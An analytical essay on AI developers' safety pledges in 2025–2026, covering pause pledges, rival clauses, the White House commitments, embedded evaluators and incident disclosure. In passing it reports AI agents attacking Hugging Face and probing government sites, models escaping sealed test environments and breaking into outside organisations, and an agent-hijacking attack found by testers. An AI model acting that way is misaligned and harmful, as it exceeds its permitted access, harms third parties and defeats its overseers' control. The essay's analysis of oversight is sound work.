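The argument about rivals has some merit. In the earlier release example, a lone pause that removed only a quarter of the risk could be a mistake even from society's point of view. But rivals existed in 2023 too, and Anthropic had considered them when it wrote that their behaviour would not excuse its own. Its forecast changed because governments had not acted, as it had hoped they would, by the time the expensive safeguards were due. The original promise therefore depended on help from governments, which Anthropic had not stated as a condition.

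### OpenAI's rival clause and the Future of Life Institute's index

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own requirements depend on competitors. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

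The duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because it lets outsiders see when a developer weakens its safeguards. But "more protective than the other developer" is a low standard if the other developer has almost no safeguards. When one developer uses a clause like this, it can also give others a reason to use theirs. Suppose four developers each require safeguards rated 10 for protectiveness, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 2. The first of the four to respond could drop to 3 and still keep its word. The other three could then cite two rivals with weaker safeguards when lowering their own.

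The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near dangerous limits. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used company policies, research papers, test results and a survey to cover 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Reviewers described the changes to pause pledges as moving the goalposts and said they had undermined safety frameworks in general.

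Anthropic still came first, with a C+, and its framework earned a B−, the best grade in that area. The reviewers evidently thought Anthropic's weakened framework was better than what its competitors had.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. These are good reasons not to read much into small differences between grades, especially as the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. These limitations matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new documents, and none of the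 four companies is accused of retreating. The comparison clearly supports the finding for Anthropic, and OpenAI's clause about rivals is consistent with it.

The index is less useful for predicting what developers would do in a crisis. Future of Life Institute staff stopped collecting evidence six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the index doesn't cover most of the year's pauses. They noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a joint pause under strict conditions, but that no company had offered to pause first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

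### The restraint of 2026

Between August and November, both companies slowed down anyway. Their announcements mixed reports of what they had already done with promises about what they would do next.

| Announcement | Action already taken | Promise about the future |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release | To keep its largest planned training run on hold, which it did for ten more days |
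| OpenAI, late September | Stopped training its latest models | To resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October | None |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Held back the initial training of its next model, planned for November | Not to start before January, and to wait longer if safety progress is unsatisfactory |
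| Anthropic, 30 November | None | To wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported the September pause, which followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of weighing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

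Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not gone on sale in October, but they cannot see whether a company is training a model. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the initial training of one set of models and would spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a pretence on that scale. A third thought Amodei would not give up trust for so small a gain, but might in the last few months before superintelligence. That exception is important because a company that expects the race to end within months has little reason to protect its reputation. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to determine whether the delay was real.

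If the pause was real, it gave up substantial progress. A developer with a three-month lead loses nearly half of it by pausing for six weeks. According to ABC News, METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress equals about twelve weeks of progress in 2025.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called it experimental and presented it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model. If the new one would make them 20% more productive, they lose less than three days' work by waiting two weeks. The main benefit of the wait is giving staff time to find faults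 in a model before that model helps build its successor.

The circumstances of each pause also affect how strongly it suggests that the developer is careful. After the Hugging Face attack, even a careless company would have wanted to avoid another incident while legislators were paying attention, so OpenAI's pauses are only modest evidence of care. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted Anthropic's delay. A careless company would have had less reason to delay under those conditions, so Anthropic's delay is better evidence. It is not conclusive, because Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed federal legislation, when power in Congress was about to change hands. A company hoping to shape that legislation would benefit from looking responsible.

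### Did earlier pledges predict any of this?

The closest match is OpenAI's August pause, which fits the rule in its framework on halting development at the Critical level. But the Hugging Face attack would probably have led to a pause even without the framework.

The later cases fit less well. OpenAI's thresholds concern dangerous abilities, but OpenAI paused in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because agents and models had acted without permission. Someone using the thresholds to forecast when OpenAI would stop would have been watching for the wrong kind of event.

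Anthropic's record is almost the opposite of what its pledges implied. In the 29 months when it was promising to pause, its best-known delay lasted about a week. Nine months after dropping that promise in February 2026, it held back a model for at least six weeks. It did so without waiting for its rivals, and without claiming the large lead that would have obliged it to delay. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because by late 2026 models were far more dangerous and Anthropic had much more money to absorb a delay. Still, a forecaster who relied on its promises would have expected long pauses before it dropped the pledge and none afterwards.

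The pledges may have been a better indication of which companies were willing to stop at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published conditions for halting development, and both later halted some of it. But Google DeepMind and Meta had made similar pledges, so having made one did little to distinguish the largest developers from each other. A wish to appear responsible could also explain both the pledges and the pauses, and two companies are too few to show that the pledges reflected anything more.

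### What withdrawing a pledge tells outsiders

In the earlier example of 200 developers, a pledge raised the chance that a developer was careful from 50% to only 60%. Suppose that keeping the pledge then becomes expensive, and that 30% of the careful developers who made it withdraw it, compared with 70% of the careless ones. The chance that a developer is careful falls from 60% to 39% if it withdraws its pledge and rises to 78% if it keeps it. Withdrawing the pledge therefore changes the estimate about twice as much as making it did.

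This calculation assumes that developers either withdraw a pledge or keep it. A careless developer can also leave the pledge on its website and ignore it when it applies. If half of the careless developers who would have withdrawn do this instead, only 35% of careless pledgers withdraw. A withdrawal then lowers the chance that a developer is careful only from 60% to 56%, so outsiders learn almost nothing about the developer's character from it.

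Critics and defenders of Anthropic disagree mainly about which of these situations it was in. The critics cited here think that if Anthropic had not withdrawn its commitment, it would have kept it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments and will instead release models whenever it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier account of such policies, which said that developers would delay "if needed" until protections were in place. The commenter thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

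Williams and Freund defend the change, though their first reaction was negative. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they point out that the exception for rivals had made its commitments conditional since 2024. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and used the exception, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They prefer the last option, because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They believe Anthropic would not have honoured the pledge if it had kept it. They concede that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, and they worry that other developers will copy the withdrawal without copying the new risk reports that came with it.

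The critics are right about the past, since Anthropic told the British government that it was acting unilaterally and put its exception for rivals in a footnote a year later. People who believed the original promise have good reason to trust the next one less, and how much less depends on how far they believed it. Someone who expected nothing has little reason to change their mind about the company's character. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy. Readers of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another LessWrong post, then argued over whether recollections of his earlier views could prove that he never had any, given how easily hindsight distorts memory.

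Outsiders can still learn about Anthropic's plans from its withdrawal of the pledge. A developer that wants to seem careful gains nothing by falsely announcing that it might not pause, so the announcement is more believable than the original pledge. The withdrawal also suggests that Anthropic doubted its safeguards would keep up, since otherwise it would have had no need to withdraw the promise. Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet had to choose between pausing alone and continuing without adequate safeguards, but that this was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic remained free to pause, however, and it did slow down alone before the year was over, so the withdrawal was too pessimistic as a forecast of its conduct.

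A developer that wanted outsiders to believe a new pledge to pause would have to make the pledge harder to withdraw. For instance, it could promise that any weakening would take effect only after a year's notice, and ask its main customers to write that notice period into their contracts. A careless developer would be reluctant to agree to this, because most leads in the industry last less than a year.

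## Pledges to test, secure and disclose

Developers give up far less by testing a model or publishing a report than by pausing, so promises to test or publish are easier to keep, and also easier for a careless developer to make. But outsiders can find out within weeks whether a developer has kept some of these promises, while the situation in which it promised to pause may not arise for years.

### Five cheaper pledges

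The answers below are judgements based on the incentives described so far.

| Pledge | Would the developer keep it for its own sake? | Would a careless developer make it too? | When would a breach show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes for faults that customers would notice, less so for rare dangers | Yes, because it chooses the tests | Perhaps never, if the tests were too easy |
| Protect model weights | Yes against competitors, less so against foreign intelligence services | Yes | Only if someone detects a theft |
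| Publish results | Yes for abilities, less so for weaknesses | Yes, unless the pledge names the results | On release day if the report is missing, much later if it is selective |
| Report incidents | Rarely | Yes, if it expects most incidents to stay hidden | When a victim, employee or journalist reveals one |
| Admit outside evaluators | Partly, because they find faults it has missed | Yes, if it controls what they see and publish | Within months |

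Developers gain from tests that make their products more reliable. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Any company selling such a product would want to find these flaws, whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

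Customers put less pressure on developers to test for rare dangers, such as models helping with weapons. A developer that makes only a general promise to test can choose easy tests, while government testers could set harder ones. PPC Land reported that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, so their support didn't help outsiders tell the three apart.

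Rivals can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A competitor has little reason to choose easy tests, unless it hopes for leniency in return. But both companies tested only models that were already public, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments

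In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched the material each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

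The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The last column of the table averages their scores.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
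|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Report abilities, limits and test results | 64% | 81% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 83% |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 44% |

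The score for marking AI-made content is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

The companies disclosed much more when disclosure helped them sell. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk the commitment listed, and only those two had agreements that let a government institute test their models.

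The scores don't show that the commitments changed what companies did, because a company got the same credit for a practice it would have adopted anyway. It also got credit for a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations, for example, earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

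### Why weight security scored worst

Theft of weights was the danger on which developers' interests seemed closest to the public's, yet 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for weight security. (The average is 17% if Palantir also scored zero, as the text of the paper has it, or 23% if it got full marks, as in the paper's table.)

This is partly because several signatories did little model development and had few weights to protect. Meta, which also scored zero, was publishing the weights of its main models at the time. But the Forum members all developed models, and weight security was their worst result too.

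Secrecy explains more of why companies disclosed so little about weight security. A detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief, and the companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that each point for weight security went to at least one company, so others could probably have disclosed more without weakening their defences.

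A company also gains little from publicising security measures it takes to protect its own profits. Suppose eight companies in ten guard their weights well, but only three of those eight say how. A method based on published evidence would put the share of companies with good security at 30%, when the true figure was 80%. The method could also overestimate, since a company can publish an excellent security policy and ignore it.

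Silence about security should change an outsider's opinion only a little. Suppose half of all companies are secure, and that 40% of the secure ones and 10% of the insecure ones publish evidence. A silent company then has a 40% chance of being secure (0.3/(0.3 + 0.45)), down from 50%.

A pledge to protect model weights can be believable without showing outsiders whether a developer is careful. Careful and careless developers both want to keep their weights from competitors, so both will make the promise and mostly keep it. Outsiders would learn more from a promise to stop disloyal employees or foreign spies, because that requires expensive controls that slow research. According to the paper, only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats by the end of 2024. Breaches of either promise are hard to see because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in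 place.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day. Amodei later described his commitment as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic's pledge extended an existing practice, since the company had already given METR internal documents and interviews with key employees for a review of a risk report in 2025.

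Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, was not very independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since forming a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

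In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a source in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work.

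On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI named four AI research organisations as evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data and records needed for agreed questions |
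| Conversations with staff | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, details of model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, including internal Slack messages |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

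CNA and Infobae (*Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026) reported Anthropic's terms for METR. These terms are the most generous of the three levels Anthropic offers, and METR is the only evaluator to have reached that level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

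The other three evaluators have narrower tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire examines what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good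 Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of what Altman promised.

The critics are right about the gap, since someone who can see only selected records and must tell management before talking properly to most colleagues does not have an employee's access in any ordinary sense. Anthropic largely kept its promise within 33 days, at least for METR. OpenAI had kept only part of its promise after 65 days, although it could still widen the access later. Outsiders learned this in about two months because the evaluators could describe the terms of their access.

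### What METR found about Anthropic's pace

METR published its most revealing report on Anthropic on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that the project had begun before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's researchers studied unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed staff.

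They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own index of test results at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises this as two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and roughly estimated that AI assistance accounted for 80% of it. On that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI assistance.

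METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the underlying speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them up to 12 times as fast.

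Outsiders could not have produced this estimate. Anthropic's technical report on an earlier model had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 because it also had data on newer, unreleased models. The estimate matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether progress has doubled in speed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not write the report, thought the threshold had already been crossed. The interval around 1.9 includes 2, so the data don't settle whether progress has doubled. But the estimate makes it harder for Anthropic to avoid the question, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis.

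Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. That is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

Readers of a redacted report can't check METR's conclusions, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR has much less to gain from a false reassurance than Anthropic does. Independence therefore matters most when the evaluator can't show its evidence. A finding by METR that a model was safe would be stronger evidence than the same finding by Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic.

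The report was also easy for Anthropic to allow. Rapid progress was awkward for a chief executive who was calling for a slowdown, but it probably impressed investors two weeks before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic's openness will face a harder test when METR finds a serious fault in the company's safeguards, since that would alarm both investors and regulators.

### What the White House Accord adds

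On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Their companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check those controls, and to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the results and make sure problems were fixed. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage in the accord stating that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

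Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, but outsiders can't infer much from the missing signatures because nobody has explained why only six signed.

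The most useful addition is the board committee. A director who has received an auditor's warning can't easily claim later that they didn't know about the problem. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord specifies no common testing method. None of the four steps requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable, and the accord falls short on both counts.

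A weak joint promise can also make it easier for a company to retreat from a stronger one of its own. When OpenAI announced its evaluators, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that it did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, while falling short of "employee-like access".

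The accord may still gain some legal force. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with others in its industry. If most developers bring in outside auditors, a developer that doesn't could find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

### Who reveals incidents

A developer gives better evidence of openness by disclosing an incident first than by admitting it after the victim has gone public. Suppose half of developers are careful, and that 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones would disclose an incident nobody else knew about. Disclosure would then raise the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%. If the victim had already gone public, perhaps 95% of careful developers and 85% of careless ones would admit their part, and an admission would raise the chance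 only to about 53%.

OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack belongs largely in the second category. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Investigators were already looking for the attacker, so staying silent would have been very risky. OpenAI did go further than a bare admission, since the research groups METR and Redwood Research were able to document what the agents had done.

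Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had escaped from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and had broken into three outside organisations. Nobody had publicly accused it, so this is stronger evidence of openness. The evidence would have been stronger still a month earlier, before the Hugging Face attack made journalists and security staff more likely to find similar cases. The incidents went back to April, so Anthropic had either failed to notice them for months or delayed telling the public.

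*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four incidents that Anthropic had disclosed by the end of September, along with disclosures by Meta and OpenAI, but none by Google. A company could be missing from the list because it had no incidents, didn't look for them, or didn't disclose them, and a count of disclosures can't show which.

Counting disclosures can penalize the more careful developer. Suppose two developers each have four incidents. One searches all its records and reports all four, while the other searches a tenth of its records and finds none. If the public judges them by the number reported, the second looks safer, and the first has a reason to search less next time. It would be better to ask how each developer searched, how long it took to report what it found, and how many incidents other people found first.

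California's lawsuit may provide some of these figures for OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If a court confirms that number, researchers could calculate what share OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. Future voluntary disclosures will be harder to interpret because developers must now report the most serious incidents to the state.

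### Promising to become checkable

When the companies promised openness, their promises did little to distinguish them. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments promised to report on their models, and Altman matched Amodei's pledge on the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI differed later, in the access each granted.

Strict enough terms can discourage careless developers from pledging to admit evaluators. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gains 6 units of benefit from the trust it earns by admitting evaluators, and loses 15 if they publish a damaging finding. With broad access, evaluators have a 10% chance of finding and publishing something damaging about a careful developer and a 60% chance for a careless one. On average, the careful developer gains 4.5 by pledging, while the careless one loses 3 and so would rather not pledge.

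If the careless developer can redact half of the damaging findings, its expected loss from them falls from 9 to 4.5, and it gains 1.5 overall. If it instead limits access so that evaluators have only a 20% chance of finding anything, it gains 3 overall. Whether the pledge is informative therefore depends on who controls redactions and access. Outsiders can correct for this by placing less trust in pledges with weaker terms. If a pledge with limited access earned only 2 in trust, the careless developer would lose 1 by making it and so would not pledge.

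A developer usually has to act on a promise to behave well only when breaking it has become profitable. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, years before it expected to need to, and withdrew the promise as the need came closer. A developer that promises to admit evaluators has to act at once, before it knows what they will find. If it keeps the promise, evaluators can also check its later claims, such as "our monitoring works", which outsiders could not otherwise verify.

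But an evaluator that reveals bad conduct may have no power to stop it. METR's report that Anthropic was speeding up did not oblige the company to slow down, though Anthropic did delay a training run later that month. Miranda Bogen, director of the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement to fix the problems they find. OpenAI has backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators, and Amodei has also called for a law.

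Until such a law passes, a developer can also stop letting outsiders check its claims. Apollo's project at OpenAI lasts four months, and OpenAI could decline to renew it just before training a more dangerous model. Outsiders would at least notice that the evaluators had left, and the timing would also be evidence.
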